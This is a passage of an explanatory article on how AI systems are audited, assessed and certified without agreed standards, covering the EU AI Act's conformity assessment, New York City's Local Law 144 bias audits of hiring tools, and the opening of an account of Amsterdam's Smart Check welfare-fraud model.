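# Bias Audits, Impact Assessments, Certification and Accreditation in the Absence of AI Standards

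## What a standard supplies, and the four instruments used without one

Bias audits, impact assessments, certification and accreditation are ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the people and organisations responsible for it. All four began in other fields. Discrimination researchers ran bias audits on employers, governments wrote impact assessments for policies and programmes, and certifiers and accreditors have long assessed products, professions and laboratories. Since the late 2010s, legislatures, companies and professional bodies have applied all four to AI in hiring, welfare and health care, and most recently to the developers of the largest models.

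Assessors in older fields can usually use a standard, an agreed document that sets requirements or a method for checking them, so that different assessors reach comparable results. AI has few standards, and hardly any set how accurate, fair or safe a system must be. People who audit or certify AI therefore often have to devise some of the criteria they check against, and how much they devise varies considerably between instruments.

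### What a full standard contains

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule for bicycle helmets is a full standard. Its basic requirement is that the helmet must limit the blow reaching the rider's head. Under its test method, a laboratory chills, heats or soaks some of the samples, then fits the helmet to a headform carrying an accelerometer and drops it from about two metres onto a flat steel anvil, and from a little over a metre onto a rounded one and a kerb-shaped one. The pass mark, the value a measurement must meet for a product to count as acceptable, is a peak headform acceleration of no more than 300 times that of gravity (300 g). The rule also restricts who can act as assessor for children's helmets. Their makers must use an outside laboratory that the Commission accepts and that is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing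 laboratories.

An assessment can have some of these elements without the others. A laboratory with no pass mark could still report a peak of 240 g, but the buyer would have to decide whether 240 was good. If each laboratory chose its own drop height, buyers could not compare results between laboratories. A laboratory that used a perfect method with a faulty accelerometer would report a precise but wrong number. Much of the confusion about AI assessment comes from treating a document that supplies one or two of the elements as if it supplied them all.

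### The four instruments

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system can be trusted. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it could do. Certification and accreditation fall under compliance assurance, while bias audits and impact assessments fall under risk assurance and so can at least begin without a standard.

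A bias audit measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. CDEI traces it to experiments in which researchers sent out pairs of equally good CVs, one under a white British name and one under a South Asian name, and compared the replies. The requirement usually comes from outside the audit, because discrimination law already forbids some unequal treatment. The auditor must still choose the measure, the groups and the test data, and either invent a pass mark or report the result without one. If a face-matching system wrongly rejects 2 in 100 men and 5 in 100 women, for example, the auditor can report a gap of three percentage points or say that women are wrongly rejected two and a half times as often, which sounds larger.

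That last choice is only partly technical, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to make it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, collected public comments on AI accountability for a report that covers standards in its chapter *Role of Standards* (2024). In its comment, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a standard for bias audits might have to specify how much variation across race or gender is permissible.

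An impact assessment is a structured account, usually made before use, of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what its owner will do about it. *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Canada's national standards body, gives the example of a system that decides on loans, where the assessment would identify whether and how much the system might affect applicants. Of the four instruments, this one depends least on anything outside the organisation, because its product is a plan, which an organisation can write without measuring anything. But the writer must then decide which harms count, how to grade them, and when the risk is too great to go ahead. CDEI says the assessor need not be independent, and warns of misunderstandings when the assessor and others have different risks in mind.

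Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. It depends almost entirely on a standard, because without stated requirements there is nothing to certify. A certifier that finds no standard must write one, along with a test method, a pass mark and a training course for its assessors. It may do this well, but the customer sees much the same certificate whether the requirements came from a long public process or from the certifier's own staff.

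Accreditation is a formal finding that a body is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. In US health care the word also covers the approval of an organisation itself, such as a hospital. Accreditation is one step further from the AI system than certification is. Of the four instruments, it is the best supplied with standards, because those for assessors are mature. For instance, ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories. But accreditation cannot fill the other three places. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory keeps good records and has no stake in the result, but not that it measures fairness correctly if nobody has agreed what correct measurement would be.

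An assessment's credibility also depends on who does it. In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own work. In second-party assessment, a customer does it, as when a hospital tries out software before buying. In third-party assessment, the assessor neither made the system nor uses it. Outsiders are generally more credible, but a good standard narrows the difference. The maker of an adult's bicycle helmet may certify the helmet itself, which is tolerable because a regulator or a rival can buy one and repeat the drop test. Without a standard, a maker can choose its own method and keep it private, so nobody else can repeat the assessment.

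Assessments also differ in their object, which may be a system, an organisation or a person. CDEI mentions the certificate that British doctors must receive on completing their training, which covers the doctor rather than any particular operation. Similarly, an assessor can examine a company's management system (its policies, roles, records and reviews for running an activity) without testing anything the company sells.

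### AI standards in late 2026

In the United States, the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and advises organisations to measure properties such as accuracy, bias and security. It is voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. NTIA notes that the framework leaves guidance on that to law and regulation.

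Another NIST programme comes closest to the helmet laboratory. Since 2002, NIST has tested the accuracy of commercial face recognition algorithms, and the results have shown differences by race and gender. NIST is competent to run these tests and applies the same method to every product, but it sets no pass mark. It publishes error rates, and the buyer decides what error rate is acceptable.

The international standards come mostly from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and uses "should" rather than the "shall" of a standard that an auditor can enforce. ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall", but its requirements apply to an organisation's management system. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification, describes how to measure the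 performance of classification models but sets no minimum.

The gap is partly deliberate. NTIA observes that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values. A standard that explains how to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level will also stay current longer, but nobody downstream can then infer from compliance that the risk is acceptable. Buying the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards that commenters had cited to NTIA would have cost over $1,700 in 2024, which is a lesser obstacle but a real one for small advocacy groups.

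Under EU product law, products built to a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, which gives companies a reason to follow the standard. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. As of that update, one harmonised standard had been published and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It pointed developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

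EN 18286 is the only finished standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. It gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, but a company can follow it fully and still not know how accurate its CV-sorting software has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in announcing that it "changes everything". CEN and CENELEC leave risk management, cybersecurity and logging to later standards.

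In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the development of EU standards for AI, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In October the Commission had proposed changes meant to cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

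### The EU AI Act's dates and assessors

The lack of standards has already helped delay part of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities.

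A high-risk system must go through conformity assessment before its provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) may put it on the market. Conformity assessment is the general name for testing, inspection, auditing and certification against set requirements. For some systems it involves a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from | Who assesses conformity |
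|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition (Annex III, point 1) | 2 December 2027 | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute "common specifications"; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
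| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I, section A) | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own safety law names, in some cases the maker |

The duties do not apply to systems already on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The division of labour in the table comes from Article 43 of the 2024 text. The European Commission's *Article 43* page summarises the rule for biometrics, and SpringLex's copy of the law includes the sentence leaving points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the provider's "internal control". The 2026 amendments changed parts of Article 43, but one of their recitals confirms that biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that involve notified bodies.

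Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process matches the documentation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces these steps in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and until a standard defines that level, the provider of a hiring tool both chooses it and reports whether the tool has met it.

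For biometric systems, the Act requires assessment by an outside notified body when there is no standard to apply. Only EN 18286 is in force, and no standard yet covers the requirements on the system itself, so biometric providers apparently cannot choose self-assessment at present. For hiring, credit and education systems, the lack of a standard does not trigger outside assessment. A notified body that examines a face recognition system will still have no harmonised criteria for deciding whether it passes.

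### Practice first, or standards first

People disagree about what to do before AI standards exist, but hardly anyone argues that AI should do without them. NTIA found that the importance of standards was uncontroversial among its commenters.

Some argue that practice must come before standards, because a committee cannot write a sound test for something nobody has tried to test. An ISO/IEC standard also takes roughly three years from proposal to publication, by the figure NTIA cites, and AI systems change faster than that. A standard written too early could fix the wrong measure in place. CDEI doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted in all contexts, and saw value in having several accepted ways of measuring bias from which people could choose. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes a small Canadian pilot of this practice-first approach, in which one accredited assessor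 and one AI company were to work through the unfinished draft of ISO/IEC 42001 together with the government's own impact assessment.

The history of bicycle helmets lends this view some support. Private bodies in the United States issued voluntary helmet standards years before the federal rule of 1998. But those standards already contained a drop test and a pass mark, so the case shows a voluntary standard becoming law, which is a smaller step than moving from scattered audits to a first standard.

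Opponents argue that assessment without standards lends credibility to systems that nobody has properly tested. They call this audit-washing, after greenwashing. A company obtains an audit or certificate to reassure people, but the check behind it is too weak or too narrow to justify that reassurance. Several organizations made versions of this charge in their comments to NTIA. The accounting firm PwC objected that, without an accepted body of standards, readers cannot tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how qualified the auditor was. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with shareholders, wrote that companies have an incentive to "social wash" their AI assessments. Global Partners Digital feared that impact assessments would give the appearance of accountability with too little substance.

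Some of these commenters have a stake in the outcome. PwC, for example, sells audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors. The passages NTIA quotes also don't measure how often weak audits have misled anyone. The incentive they describe is still plausible, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor and also helps to choose the metric can push for a flattering one.

If an auditor publishes the method, data and figures behind an assessment, other people can repeat the work, argue about it and eventually agree on a better version. Practice could turn into a standard this way. A certificate that gives only a verdict doesn't let others check or improve the method, however careful the work was.

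## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI products. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring tools have had to have the tools audited every year by an outsider and publish a summary of the results. The law specifies how auditors must calculate bias, but it sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable and no qualifications for auditors.

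### Voluntary audits by pymetrics and HireVue

Two vendors of hiring software had already bought audits of their own. In 2020 pymetrics, whose software scored job applicants on short computer games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson et al., 2021), co-written by pymetrics employees, describes the work. The researchers could read the company's source code and run tests on data, which is more access than most auditors get. But they agreed the scope with the company in advance, and it centred on whether pymetrics checked each model for unequal selection rates before release, as it told its customers it did. The researchers found that it did, but they did not study whether people who did well at the games also did well at the job.

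HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing to conduct an audit. The audit covered only one use, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the auditors had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the report, objected in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the audit was too narrow to support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general.

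Each vendor paid for its audit and had a say in what the auditors would examine. Local Law 144 did not change who paid, but it reduced vendors' say over the scope by prescribing a minimum set of calculations.

### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for jobs or promotions.

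The statute does not define "substantially", but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined it in a rule adopted in 2023. Under that rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. The law therefore does not apply to an employer that gives equal weight to a CV-scoring tool and a recruiter's opinion. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and they do not have to register that decision with anyone.

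The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explained the rest of the law's scope in a list of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers jobs done at a New York City office at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to one. It applies to early screening as well as the final decision. It does not apply to software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because nobody has yet applied for a particular post. The employer is responsible for having the audit done, but vendors may arrange one and share it with their customers, and many do.

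An auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rule disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. Auditors are still generally paid by the companies whose tools they audit, as are auditors of frontier AI developers. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the rule does not require auditors to have training, accreditation or experience.

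Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date, a summary of its results and the date it starts using the tool. The summary must explain the data and give the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool.

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using such a tool, and the notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

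A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000, plus any penalties for missing notices. The penalties do not depend on the audit's result. The department enforces the audit, publication and notice requirements, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

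### How an auditor calculates the result

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio. In the city's worked example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

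The auditor repeats this for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and then for the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can reveal gaps that the broader categories hide. In the same example, Native Americans as a whole have a ratio of 0.85, but Native American women have 0.789, the lowest of the 23 ratios. Only 17 Native American women applied, however, and the tool advanced seven. Advancing one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants and the group's rate.

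Even the city's example appears to contain an error. Its table for race shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants advancing, an impact ratio of 0.97, but its table combining race and sex shows 172 of 395, which would make the ratio about 0.84.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. In the city's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

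An auditor can follow the rule exactly and still miss a large disparity among the top scorers, because the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and employers seldom hire from the whole top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

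The rule also normally requires an audit to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. An employer may rely on records from other employers if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. Statisticians describe results, such as a difference between two rates, as statistically significant, but the term has no settled meaning for a whole audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has neither defined it nor set requirements for test data, in order to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". The department is thus applying the argument for practice before standards to a compulsory law.

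Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and auditors may not guess either from a name or other clues. The rule requires the auditor to report how many people were left out of the calculation because their sex or race was unknown.

### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits tend to look for the number 0.8, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.9 can reflect a gap far too big to be chance if the groups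 are very large, while a ratio of 0.79 among 17 applicants may be due to chance.

Local Law 144 uses the same calculation as the federal guidelines but sets no threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking another. The department has confirmed in its published answers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit.

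Under federal employment law, a low impact ratio would support only the first step of a discrimination case. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps that courts generally follow. The person suing must first show that a practice affects groups unequally. The employer may then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the employer does so, the person suing must prove that a less discriminatory alternative could have met the same need. A published impact ratio helps with the first step, but the third may require evidence about a model that the vendor treats as a trade secret.

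In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects. The order did not change Local Law 144, whose calculations do not depend on federal enforcement, but it made federal agencies less likely to act on a low impact ratio.

### How pooled data can hide opposite gaps

Employers are allowed to share an audit, so a published ratio might not match the results of any one of them. For example, if two employers use the same tool with different settings and for different jobs, and the auditor combines their records, the combined ratio might not be accurate for either employer.

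| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | Women, 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | Men, 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| Pooled | 120 of 400 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | Women, 0.83 | 0.66 to 1.04 |

Employer A selects women at well under four-fifths of the men's rate, and Employer B selects men at half the women's rate. Pooling their data gives a ratio of 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold, and both employers could lawfully post that figure.

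The interval in the last column shows how far chance alone might move a ratio. For the pooled data, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of (1/100 − 1/400 + 1/120 − 1/400), or about 0.115. Multiplying 0.83 by e raised to the power of 1.96 × 0.115 gives the upper limit, 1.04, and dividing by the same factor gives the lower limit, 0.66. The pooled audit is compatible with both equal treatment and a clear breach of the four-fifths rule. Each employer's interval excludes 1, so separate figures would have shown a real difference at both employers, in opposite directions. The city does not require separate figures or intervals, nor does it require the employers in a pool to be hiring for the same kind of job.

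### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the first large check on compliance, made within months of the law taking effect. 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The students could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The published results may also look better than they should, since an employer with bad figures has an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply to it. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the study collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact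 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. A fifth of the ratios had information missing, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), which looks at the same problem from the auditors' side. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and some feared that the law's loose wording would let companies cherry-pick. Groves and colleagues also traced how industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool while the city was writing its rule. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem was, and auditors have a commercial interest in a law that covers more tools. But their complaint about access to data is credible, because the law gives auditors no right to demand it.

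Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid such tools, even though the city was not yet enforcing it. If that was common, a missing audit could sometimes mean that the law had worked, because the employer had chosen not to use the software.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six with two members at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting each combination of tool, job, employer, auditor and year as one audit. Eleven auditors had carried them out, and 31 organisations had posted them. The collection included about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to handle applications,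 though much of it may fall outside the law's definition.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit in the city's format contains 23 ratios. Many of these are for small groups, so even a tool that treated everyone alike would sometimes produce a low one. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, the tool selected or scored a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

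An impact ratio takes a single division, but auditors did not all calculate it in the same way, so the rule did not produce comparable results. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

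Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will produce ratios close to 1 for any large group, however biased the real tool is. Another report had exactly the same selection rate for every group.

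JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audit reports on HireVue's tools with so many identical figures that the reports probably drew on the same analyses of pooled historical data. The rule permits this, but applicants to JetBlue could not tell how much of the audit, if any, concerned JetBlue.

Missing information about applicants was the most serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was unknown for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the sex or race of *x* others is unknown, the group's true rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged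 to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

The city's first example has 250 applicants whose sex or race/ethnicity is unknown. By this method, with the men's rate held fixed, the women's ratio of 0.979 could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. For Native Americans, with 41 known applicants, the published ratio of 0.85 could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

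On these assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below the rule of thumb's threshold of 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic make-up as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The true share is unknown.

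Companies often described these results with more confidence than the data justified. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version gave no applicant numbers. The law sets no pass mark, so one auditor used its own and declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

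### What an impact ratio cannot show

Even a perfect audit under Local Law 144, with complete data, would leave most questions about a hiring tool unanswered. If a tool picked applicants at random, every large group would have an impact ratio near 1, which is a very good result, but the employer would learn nothing about who could do the job. To find out whether a tool predicts performance, an assessor has to compare its scores with how people later perform at work, which the law does not require.

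A tool can also select two groups at the same rate but make more mistakes about one of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each would do the job well. The tool advances 40 men, all of them capable, and 40 women, 20 of them capable. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the tool has rejected 20% of the capable men and 60% of the capable women. Comparing error rates between groups, as Amsterdam did for a welfare-fraud model, would reveal this difference. That comparison is difficult in hiring because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

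A low impact ratio does not show why selection rates differ between groups. In the published comments on New York City's draft rule, one respondent objected that an audit consisting only of impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. A tool that checks for a forklift licence will select men at a higher rate than women if a larger share of the male applicants hold one. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the job requires driving a forklift, which an impact ratio does not show.

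The law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed went no further, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy, which are also familiar grounds of discrimination in hiring. Extending the ratio to disability would be awkward, because a single rate for disabled applicants would average together people whom the tool scores differently. A video interview tool, for example, may mark down someone with a stammer but have no effect on someone who uses a wheelchair.

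The audit also covers only the tool. A recruiter or a second tool later in the process may undo the first tool's disparity or make it worse, so an applicant who wants to know whether the employer hires fairly needs figures for the whole process.

### Enforcement by the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, so the state auditors tested the complaints line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that carries out these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

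City officials had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, none yet confirmed, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The gap suggests that the two groups applied different criteria to the same documents. The city had made little use of its formal workbook for such investigations or of the technology office available to advise on them.

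All 32 companies were on lists that researchers had compiled from published audits. The comparison therefore covers only employers that had made some effort to comply, not the much larger number that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track them, review audits more thoroughly and watch for missed annual renewals. It declined to examine why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Applicants who never learn that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss the employers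 that publish nothing.

The city has changed little in the law since then. Its official pages do not support reports that the rule was amended in June 2026. In late July 2026, the rule's official page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, showed only the version in force since 5 July 2023. The department's general page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment in late August. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) concerns these tools but only orders a study of how they affect the city's own employees.

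Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how the department has gained money, staff and a research division under him, and advises employers to make an inventory of their hiring tools. However, the rules the department had proposed by November dealt with hidden fees and customer-service chatbots.

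### Disclosure as the aim

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reply that critics mistake its purpose, which is to publish figures that applicants, lawyers and regulators can use under existing discrimination laws. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rule by the research institute Data & Society, describes a law that makes employers account openly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. A fixed pass mark might even do harm, if employers adjusted their tools to reach 0.80 and then stopped checking for bias.

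The law has had some success on these terms. Before 2023, outsiders could find almost no impact ratios for commercial hiring tools. The research that exposed random test data, shared results and missing applicants relied on documents that the law required to be published. Vendors also no longer decide alone what an audit measures.

But disclosure works only if people can find and understand the information. Trained researchers needed more than a year to locate 116 audits, because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit at the same address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues collected 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, a disclosure the law expressly requires, and in 62% they could not tell which jobs the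 tool was for.

Most of these faults can be fixed inexpensively, without agreement on what fairness is. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, in a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number. They also recommend that the agency keep all audits, old and new, on one public page.

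## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should look into. The city tested it more thoroughly than New York requires employers to test hiring software. It compared the model's errors between groups, looked for the same errors in its caseworkers' decisions, and repeated the comparison in live use. In November 2023 the city dropped the model because it could not rule out discrimination.

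The evidence comes from the city's documents and from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports (a non-profit newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in its methodology that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, few public bodies have given outsiders this much access to a system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds that evidence on how such systems behave in practice is still limited.

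### The model and its training data

Normally, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real error. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much must repay the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) points out.

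Amsterdam officials knew the risks of using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. The Dutch government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out nationality, sex, age and postcode. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One investigator then checked whether the flag was justified, another carried out the full investigation, and a third official decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the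 Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the model learned from officials' judgements of which cases had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these were subjective. If officials had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would learn to do the same. Second, officials had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

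### Approval from experts and objections from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also completed several impact assessments, including the Dutch government's assessment of fundamental rights.

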